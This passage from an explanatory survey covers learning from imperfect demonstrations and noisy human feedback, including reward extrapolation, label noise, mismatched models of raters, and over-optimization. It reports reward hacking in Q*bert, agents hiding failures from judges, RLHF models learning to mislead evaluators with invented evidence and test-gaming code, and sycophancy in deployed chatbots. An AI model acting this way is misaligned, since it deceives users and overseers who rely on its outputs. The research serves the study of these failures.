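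### When the inferred reward extrapolates wrongly

When all the demonstrations are poor, ranking them shows what makes play less bad, which may differ from what makes good play excellent. In Pong, all the demonstrations given to T-REX were losses. It learned a reward that favored long games, probably because the better losers kept the ball in play for longer, and the resulting policy neither won nor lost by much. In a simulated task where a four-legged robot must run as far as possible, T-REX covered a distance of 7, although its best demonstration had covered 55.

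T-REX and D-REX both earned their huge scores in Q\*bert in ways that would not satisfy a person who wanted the game played properly. The T-REX policy learned to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained. Its learned reward predicted true scores poorly in this game, so the high score was partly luck. The D-REX policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

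Brown and colleagues prove that the learner is sure to beat the demonstrations if

$$J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\pi_{\text{demo}}) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the room for improvement. On the right, $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation, $\gamma$ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the new policy's experience differs from the best policy's. A poor demonstrator is easier to beat because it leaves more room for improvement. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 requires the demonstrations to fall short by more than 2 points. The condition is hard to check because $\epsilon_{\max}$ includes errors in situations that no demonstration reached.

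*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes the related criticism that both methods train the policy against a fixed reward, which may be wrong once the policy reaches unfamiliar situations. It also questions whether more noise always makes play worse. The cloned Mario that got stuck against obstacles may be a counterexample, since an occasional random jump might free him.

### Demonstrators with a known shortfall

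Rankings are no help when the demonstrators are equally good at different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start instead from a declared limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best policy. They keep every reward $r$ that is consistent with all the limits:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \;\le\; \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

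Suppose a task has three equally important steps, each with a right and a wrong way to do it. Three demonstrators each get a different step wrong, and each declares a loss of at most a third of the points. A reward that favored the wrong way on only the third step would make the first demonstrator wrong on two steps, which exceeds the declared limit. There are eight possible combinations of favored ways, and the limits rule out all but the true one, even though no demonstrator did the whole task correctly.

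A vote would also solve this example, but not the grid-world that Kim and colleagues used as a test. It had 20 portals, and each of the 20 demonstrators knew what to do at only one, so at every portal the other 19 acted as if it weren't there. With their method, the error of the inferred reward, measured as the shortfall of the truly best policy under that reward, fell from 0.39 with one demonstrator to 0.04 with all 20. A standard method that fits a reward to the pooled demonstrations barely improved, from 0.56 to 0.55.

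Another experiment tested a language model on arithmetic with five tools, using simulated demonstrators who each knew one tool. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The standard method averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant score would get.

The limits are hard to know. If the stated shortfall is too small, the method can rule out the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while watching performance on validation data, but this requires some other way to measure performance. Many rewards usually fit even correct limits, so the method picks the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor.

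### Explaining what was wrong

Feedback on individual actions gives the learner more information than a ranking of whole attempts. In *FOSSIL*, McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) trained a model to follow instructions in a small grid world, such as picking up a particular object. They replaced two thirds of the perfect demonstrations with ones that contained random wrong actions and their corrections. A program then added written feedback on whether an action was good and why to the model's input.

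On unfamiliar combinations of color and shape, a model trained on perfect demonstrations succeeded 17% of the time. Adding flawed demonstrations without feedback gave 15%, and adding them with language feedback gave 68%. Using numerical rewards instead gave 70%, so the benefit didn't depend on language.

Some of this gain may come from hints, because the model also received feedback during the test. When the team withheld the feedback or replaced it with random sentences, performance collapsed for models trained on language feedback alone. Models that also received numerical rewards and learned to predict the feedback kept 70% to 80% of their performance. The flaws in the demonstrations were also random mistakes, not a habit that every demonstrator shared.

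Yang and colleagues use language only during training. Hand-written rules describe how far the task has progressed at each recorded action, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. A network learns to predict these descriptions from situations and actions. The policy then learns to copy a small set of expert demonstrations, with an extra penalty when the network predicts that the expert's description is unlikely for the policy's action. On a task where a robot puts a lid on a box, this raised the success rate of cloning from 55% to 80%.

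The descriptions have to be accurate. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote them, the success rate was 55%, no better than with no descriptions. Its advice on movement matched the rules only 19% of the time. Simple category labels with the same content as the sentences reached a success rate of 82%, which again suggests that the content matters more than the wording. This method uses poor demonstrations to make better use of a few good ones, and it also doesn't try to exceed the experts.

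### Operators held back by their controls

Demonstrators may know exactly what to do but be limited by the controls. If a joystick moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time, even an expert's demonstration is slow and jerky. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps the demonstrator's goal without making the robot copy the movements. It trains a network to estimate how close each situation is to the goal, with a target of $\delta^{k}$ for a situation $k$ steps before the end of a demonstration, where $\delta$ is slightly below 1. The robot receives a reward whenever it gets closer to the goal.

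Earlier methods of this kind gave situations outside the demonstrations a value near zero, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues fill in these values from the robot's own attempts. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated route 50 steps from the goal and rejoins it 10 steps from the goal. Situations along this shortcut then get values that rise smoothly from the value where the robot left the route to the value where it rejoined, so the robot earns a steady reward for taking it.

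With joystick demonstrations, a real robot arm trained this way in simulation took 12 seconds to pick up and move an object, compared with 100 seconds for a cloned policy. The approach needs a task with a clear end state, and it treats the operator's slowness as a limitation to overcome. Sometimes people limit a robot's speed for safety, and a reward for reaching the goal sooner doesn't account for that.

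### Corrections and practice

The robotics company Physical Intelligence combines several of these ideas in RECAP (2025), a method for improving robot policies after they have learned from demonstrations. The robot attempts the task, an operator takes over when it starts to fail, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. RECAP uses these predictions to mark each recorded action as better or worse than expected, and it marks the operators' corrections as better.

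The policy then learns to imitate all the recordings, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input. When the developers run the trained policy, they set the mark to "good". This way the policy can learn from poor attempts without reproducing them. Training also stays close to ordinary cloning, which avoids some of the instability that hurt offline reinforcement learning on robomimic.

The company reported that RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry. Because the data include the robot's own attempts, the robot can discover faster methods than its operators demonstrated. But the marks depend on people's labels, so if people accept badly folded shirts as successes, the policy learns to fold quickly without learning to fold well.

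## Errors in human comparisons

A rater who accepts a badly folded shirt may have made a one-time mistake, or may never check the sleeves. As with demonstrations, averaging over many labels cancels out occasional mistakes but not habitual ones. In RLHF, however, a reward model learns the raters' errors, and the policy then learns whatever behavior that model scores highly.

### Labels that flip at random

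Suppose people prefer summary A to summary B 80% of the time, but each recorded choice flips with probability $\varepsilon$, for example because the rater clicked the wrong button. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write the share of recorded choices that favor A as

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is 68%. Most labels still favor A, as they would for any flip probability below one half, but the margin over an even split shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18. The number of labels needed to find the preferred summary grows roughly with one over the square of the margin, so noisy data require $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8 times as many. A standard bound guarantees that the majority is right with 95% probability after 17 clean labels or 47 noisy ones.

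Flips also distort the size of rewards. If 20% of labels are flipped, an 80% preference looks like 68%, and the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 1.39 points to 0.75. A 99% preference looks like 79%, and the gap falls from 4.6 points to 1.35. Large gaps shrink most, so the reward model can barely distinguish a clearly better summary from a vastly better one.

Agreement between labelers gives a rough idea of how often real labels are wrong. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If every pair had one right answer and labelers made mistakes independently, each would have to be wrong about 16% of the time. Differences of taste also lower agreement, so the true error rate may be smaller. Mistakes that all the labelers make don't lower agreement, so this estimate misses them.

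### How much noise a reward model tolerates

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons with seven possible labels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced some of the labels with random ones and tested the model on two benchmarks with clean labels, where guessing scores about 50%.

| Training labels replaced | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
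|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Replacing a label with a random one does less damage than flipping it, because three of the seven possible labels still point the right way. With half the labels replaced, only about 21% point the wrong way, which is close to the 20% flipped in the example above. At that level, scores on safety questions fell only from 89.7% to 87.8%, while scores on reasoning questions fell from 80.4% to 61.9%. The reasoning score rose to 72.4% with even more noise, so single results here can be off by several points.

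Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label one level up or down, and the reward model did as well as before (84.6% on RewardBench). They call these changes systematic noise, but the direction of each change was random and none could reverse a preference. The test therefore doesn't show that reward models withstand consistent bias.

Results for the policies trained on noisy labels vary widely. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 10% more flipped labels can lower a language model's win rate by 30%. For simulated robot control, *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that 10% wrong labels can dramatically reduce performance. But in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), flipping 40% of the labels in two language datasets lowered the win rate of ordinary DPO by only about five points in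 each. The amount of data probably explains part of this difference. Robot experiments often use few comparisons, so errors average out less than they do in the 20,000 comparisons per dataset that Nishimori and colleagues used.

### Estimates for real datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

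| Dataset | Who labeled it | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two highest figures are hard to accept as error rates. If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF were random reversals, no model could agree with more than 61% of its held-out labels, but Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter preference model agreed with about 72% of those in the helpfulness part of the dataset.

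A flagged label may be a mistake, but it may also reflect an unusual preference, a close call or a poor classifier. Pan and colleagues also model the quality of single answers instead of pairs, so a good answer that lost to an even better one might look mislabeled. The low figures, on the other hand, may underestimate errors, because if all the raters share a bias, the classifier learns it too and their biased labels look correct.

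### Limiting the pull of a wrong label

Under the usual reward-model loss, a single wrong label can have a large effect on training. If the model scores the rejected answer ten points above the chosen one, the loss for that pair is about 10. If the model's ranking was correct and the label was wrong, training pushes the model toward the wrong ranking.

Nishimori and colleagues propose symmetric losses instead. Let $z$ be the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ equals the same constant $K$ for every $z$. With a flip probability of $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is then

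$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) \;=\; (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

The right-hand side is the clean loss, scaled down and shifted by a constant. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the same reward minimizes both. The sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{z})$, has this property, and it never exceeds 1 however strongly the model's prediction contradicts a label.

In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit should win, the usual loss and the sigmoid loss were about equally accurate on clean labels (90% and 91%). With 20% of the labels flipped, their accuracy fell to 74% and 86%, and with 40% flipped, to 58% and 69%. The sigmoid loss helped less on language. With 40% of the labels flipped, a version of DPO with the sigmoid loss won 60.7% of comparisons on UltraFeedback, compared with 55.5% for ordinary DPO. A language model judged these comparisons,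 so the win rates don't directly measure what people prefer.

A symmetric loss recovers the order of the rewards but not their size. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough for the trained policy to improve on the reference policy. The size still matters because RLHF weighs reward against the KL penalty, and rewards of the wrong size distort that trade-off.

The proof also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but people make more mistakes when two answers are similar in quality, or long and hard to read. Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip probability for each pair from the lengths of the answers, how unlikely their wording is under the model, and the gap between their implied rewards. Pairs whose labels look unreliable count for less in training, and a label that looks more likely wrong than right can even push the model toward the answer marked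 as worse. *RIME* discards labels that conflict with the current reward model and reverses the ones that conflict most.

These methods can remove useful labels along with bad ones. A label that contradicts the model may come from the one rater who noticed a false claim. If 68% of the labels for a single pair favor A, it could be that 68% of people prefer A, or that 80% do and some of the labels were flipped. Telling these apart requires information from outside the data, such as the same raters' answers when asked again.

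### A small mistake in the assumed model of choice

Suppose a rater picks the longer answer without reading either one in 20% of comparisons. When two answers are equally good, the longer one then wins 60% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.4 points higher. Collecting a million more comparisons this way would only make the estimate of that 0.4 more precise. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, name length and phrasing among the surface features that reward models tend to overvalue.

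The error is in how the Bradley-Terry formula links rewards to choices. It doesn't account for raters who choose without reading the responses, so it treats every choice as evidence about quality.

If even 1% of comparisons are randomly flipped, a formula that ignores the flips can distort some rewards. A 99.9% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 6.9 points, but with 1% flips it looks like 98.9%, or 4.5 points. A 60% preference hardly changes. The reward model therefore understates the difference between an acceptable answer and a terrible one, which may matter most.

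*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in the worst case, the distortion has no useful limit when rewards are inferred from demonstrations with continuous actions. In its example, one unknown number sets whether low or high actions earn more. The person behaves exactly as the developer assumes, except that when low actions are best, the person is also unusually likely to choose actions in a narrow range around one high value. The range is so narrow that the person's overall behavior barely differs from the assumption. But if that exact value appears in the data, the developer wrongly concludes that high actions are best.

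Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because it needs a quirk at exactly the recorded actions. Under a further condition they prove a much more reassuring bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred ones. The policy $\pi^*$ is how the person acts, $\tilde\pi$ is how the developer assumes the person acts, and $c$ measures how sharply the likelihood of the person's actions peaks as the reward parameters vary. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the bound. The condition roughly requires that raising the reward of an option never makes people less likely to choose it. It fails in at least one simple navigation problem.

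Experiments agreed with the reassuring result. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play wrongly inferred where they were trying to land, and its error fell steadily as its model of the players improved.

The learner in these experiments had to infer a single number, such as the position of the pad. A reward model for language has billions of parameters, so it can be wrong in many more ways that are hard to detect. The worst-case proof also requires continuous actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice between two answers.

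### Pooling people who disagree

Most reward models give each answer one score, as if all the comparisons came from the same person. Suppose 60% of raters like short summaries best, then medium ones, then long ones. The other 40% like medium ones best, then long ones, then short ones. Nobody makes mistakes, and every pair of styles comes up equally often.

| Style | Wins against the other two | Average |
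|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% against medium, 60% against long | 60% |
| Medium | 40% against short, 100% against long | 70% |
| Long | 40% against short, 0% against medium | 20% |

With equal numbers of each pair, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks the styles by their average win rate, so medium gets the highest score. The model predicts that medium beats short 58% of the time, although 60% of raters chose short. The ranking depends on which alternatives are in the data, and short would have ranked first if the developers had never collected any long summaries.

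The developers never decided that medium was the better compromise, though it may well be, since it is nobody's last choice. Hong and colleagues list this among the open problems of reward learning, which doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

Pooling also hides how strongly people feel. A 60% win rate can mean that everyone slightly prefers A, or that 60% of people firmly want A and 40% firmly want B. The reward gap is 0.4 points in both cases. Always writing A suits the first population fairly well but fails two fifths of the second. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help distinguish the two populations without a record of who made them, but developers who keep that record can check whether the same people keep choosing the same side.

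### Judges who see only part of the work

When developers pool raters, the learning algorithm lacks information about the raters. Missing information can also affect the ratings themselves. For example, a user who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages the chatbot read.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case. In its main example, an AI agent installs software and a person judges it by its log. If the installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the agent has redirected its error messages so that the system discards them. A log without errors could then mean that the agent hid a failure or that it did nothing.

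For example, suppose that leaving the computer alone is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because it takes longer to find. A judge who sees no error in the log and thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent did nothing values the log at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. This is higher than −5, so the judge prefers the hidden failure to the visible one, and RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. The judge would prefer the visible failure if they were at least 84% sure that a log with no visible error meant a hidden failure.

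In general, RLHF maximizes how good the behavior looks. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected return of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the return that judges would estimate from what they see. The difference between them has two parts:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) \;=\; \bar E^{+}(\pi) - \bar E^{-}(\pi)$$

$\bar E^{+}$ is the average amount by which judges overrate the policy's trajectories, counting zero when they don't, and $\bar E^{-}$ is the average amount by which they underrate them. If the policy that looks best differs in true value from the policy that is best, it has a lower $J$ and at least as high a $J_{\text{obs}}$, so the left side is larger for it. Judges must therefore overrate it more than the best policy, underrate it less, or both.

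Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation, as in the case of the hidden error. They call the second overjustification, in which the policy gives up some real value to make a good impression. For example, an agent might fill its log with needless detail because judges would otherwise doubt that the installation had worked. Neither term implies that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

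Judges would not be fooled if they knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, because they would know how often it hides errors. That is unrealistic, so Lang and colleagues also ask what a learner could infer if it knew what judges believe when they see a given log, though this too is a large assumption. In some cases the learner can then work out the true return, up to a constant. In others, several returns fit the same judgments, and the learner cannot tell which is true however many comparisons it sees.

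### Answers that are wrong but convincing

Judges can also miss mistakes in the answers they are shown, because checking takes time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes this worse. They started with two 7-billion-parameter models already trained by imitation. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They then trained both with reinforcement learning and had people judge answers from before and after this training, without telling them which were which.

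For the questions, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

The question-answering model was trained against two reward models. One had learned from judgments on the same kind of question, and the other from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Human judgments of programs were too few to train a reward model, so the programming reward was automatic, and a program scored a point if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward was not human feedback, but it imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4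 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, same-task judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the answers after training, but the answers were hardly more correct. With the same-task reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

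The trained question-answering model still invented evidence, but made it more believable, for example by citing precise statistics from studies. It also stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so the students had to rely on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

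Several checks support the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse individually, depending on the setup, even though they spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on answers from before the training. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less. The problem therefore came from the rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

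Developers can't rely on a model's internal activity to reveal these errors. One detector recognized almost all the flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model. However, the models were small, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits and might have caught more of the errors with more time.

### Judges who like agreement

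Raters may also notice an error but still like the answer because it agrees with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to look for the source of sycophancy. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A simple statistical model used these features to predict the raters' choices and was right on 71% of held-out pairs, about as often as Anthropic's much larger preference model.

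Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points, but RLHF can turn a small preference into a large one. If a feature wins 56% of otherwise even comparisons, it adds 0.24 to the reward. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal RLHF policy multiplies the odds of that feature by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11.

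Chatbots of the time were sycophantic, as these data would suggest. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by up to 27%. But the preference model used for Claude 2 didn't favor every form of sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against it, some forms increased and others decreased.

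On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began rolling it back because the model had become sycophantic. In May, the company wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

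OpenAI's tests had not caught the update's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch check for sycophancy and released the update. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't easily detect sycophancy, because sycophancy can make users like the model more.

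Human judgments may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) measured it in 13 versions of open models from different points in training. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained, but present in every later version. Later training stages include supervised fine-tuning, so models may learn some of this behavior by imitating agreeable answers. When the objection named a specific alternative, most of the later versions gave up confident answers as often as uncertain ones.

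Such tests count changed answers, which isn't quite the same as measuring flattery. An assistant should often change its answer when the user is right or has good reason to doubt it. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) also point out that research on sycophancy doesn't measure how people perceive it.

### Whether people judge better than they demonstrate

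A common argument for RLHF is that people judge work better than they produce it. Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models makes a version of this argument from experience with annotators, whose written answers varied a great deal and were sometimes poor. The report suggests that annotators differ less when they compare two answers than when they write their own, but it doesn't measure this difference.

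Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which is well above chance but still leaves frequent disagreement. Raters who share a misconception can also agree on a wrong answer.

The argument for using human comparisons is strongest when a result is easy to see but hard to produce, such as a simulated robot's backflip. But people can misjudge even behavior they have watched. In some Atari games, the crowdworkers who ranked videos for T-REX were often wrong.

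The argument fails when checking an answer is as hard as producing it. To check an answer about a long passage, a judge has to find the relevant part and understand it, which is most of the work of answering the question. Even before RLHF, Wen and colleagues' evaluators were wrong on more than 40% of the questions, although each question had only two answers to choose from. People can do this task, however, since the correct answers in the dataset came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

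That suggests comparing the two methods at equal human effort, which none of these experiments did. In twenty minutes, an expert could write one careful answer or make about six hurried comparisons. For a backflip, the comparisons are clearly more useful. For a question about a long document, the careful answer may teach the model more, and training on it doesn't reward the model for merely sounding right.

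Programs fall in between, because running a test is quick but covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. Other language models can help judges by suggesting test cases, pointing out flaws, splitting a task into smaller parts or arguing for opposing answers. Wen and colleagues caution that researchers have tried most of these aids only on ordinary mistakes, not on subtle and misleading ones.

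## Over-optimizing a learned reward

Even raters who never make mistakes can judge only a tiny fraction of the outputs a policy could produce, so a reward model has to estimate the quality of the rest. Over-optimization is training the policy to maximize those estimates past the point where the true quality of its outputs begins to fall. The learned reward keeps rising, so the training curve doesn't show the decline.

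Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimization with human judges. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters came close to the accuracy of a single rater. But when they optimized summarizers harder and harder against a learned reward, raters liked the summaries more at first and then less. Eventually the learned reward was negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

### Why accuracy on ordinary outputs isn't enough

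Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons of outputs from the same policies that supplied the training comparisons. A good result shows that the model can judge outputs like those, but reinforcement learning then changes what the policy produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, argues that a reward model must also be reliable on the outputs the policy will produce as it is optimized.

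Over-optimization is reinforcement learning's form of distribution shift. A driving policy trained by imitation reaches unfamiliar situations through its own small mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning systematically moves a policy toward unfamiliar outputs, because it makes high-scoring outputs more common, including any that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

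Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible outputs. A slightly simplified version looks like this:

| Output | Probability before training | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned reward is 60% of the true quality, plus 0.4 points for an irrelevant feature that only C has. If developers test the reward model on pairs of different outputs sampled from the untrained policy, it picks the better output 92% of the time, because nearly all the pairs compare A with B.

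Recall that the ideal RLHF policy tilts the original probabilities by a factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | A | B | C | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

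Mild optimization mainly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. C starts out 24.5 times rarer than A. When $\beta = 0.1$, C's lead of 0.1 points multiplies its odds relative to A by only 2.7, so C remains rarer. When $\beta = 0.02$, the same lead multiplies those odds by 148, which makes C more common than A.

In Gans's original version, A and B also have a little of the irrelevant feature, so C leads A by only 0.02 points. Average quality is still 0.85 at $\beta = 0.02$ but falls to 0.55 at $\beta = 0.005$. The safe amount of optimization therefore depends on the size of errors the developers don't know about.

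### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing this curve with human judges would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score, the gold reward, was the experiment's trusted measure of quality. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of them to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold reward.

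They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The policy itself doesn't change, but selection still shifts the distribution of answers. The KL divergence from the original policy is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.4 nats for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.)

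With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

$$\text{Best-of-n: } d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{Reinforcement learning: } d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the formula gives zero gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

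Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to reward models failing outside their training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the length at which they stop improving. Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the score is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

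Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The team found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but didn't over-optimize more.

### How much improvement the comparisons can support

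Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply such a formula. In their model, the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move at most $K$ nats from where it started. The average gain in true quality is then at most

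$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, and both limits follow from this. A budget of $K$ nats is enough to pick the best of roughly $e^K$ answers. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the comparisons contain no information about any others.

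Suppose $p$ is 1%. With 100,000 comparisons, the data limit is 7.6 nats, so the gain can't exceed $3.9\sigma$ however far the policy moves. With a million comparisons, the data limit is 9.9 nats and the bound on the gain is $4.5\sigma$, which is only 14% higher for ten times as much labeling. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain within a constant factor of the bound, even when the labels are noisy.

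To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. With each trained model, they scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the largest gain in gold reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached at any $n$. They also reweighted the same answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, which approximates the ideal RLHF policy.

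A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest model with best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. A line in $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the main finding that returns diminish very quickly as $M$ grows.

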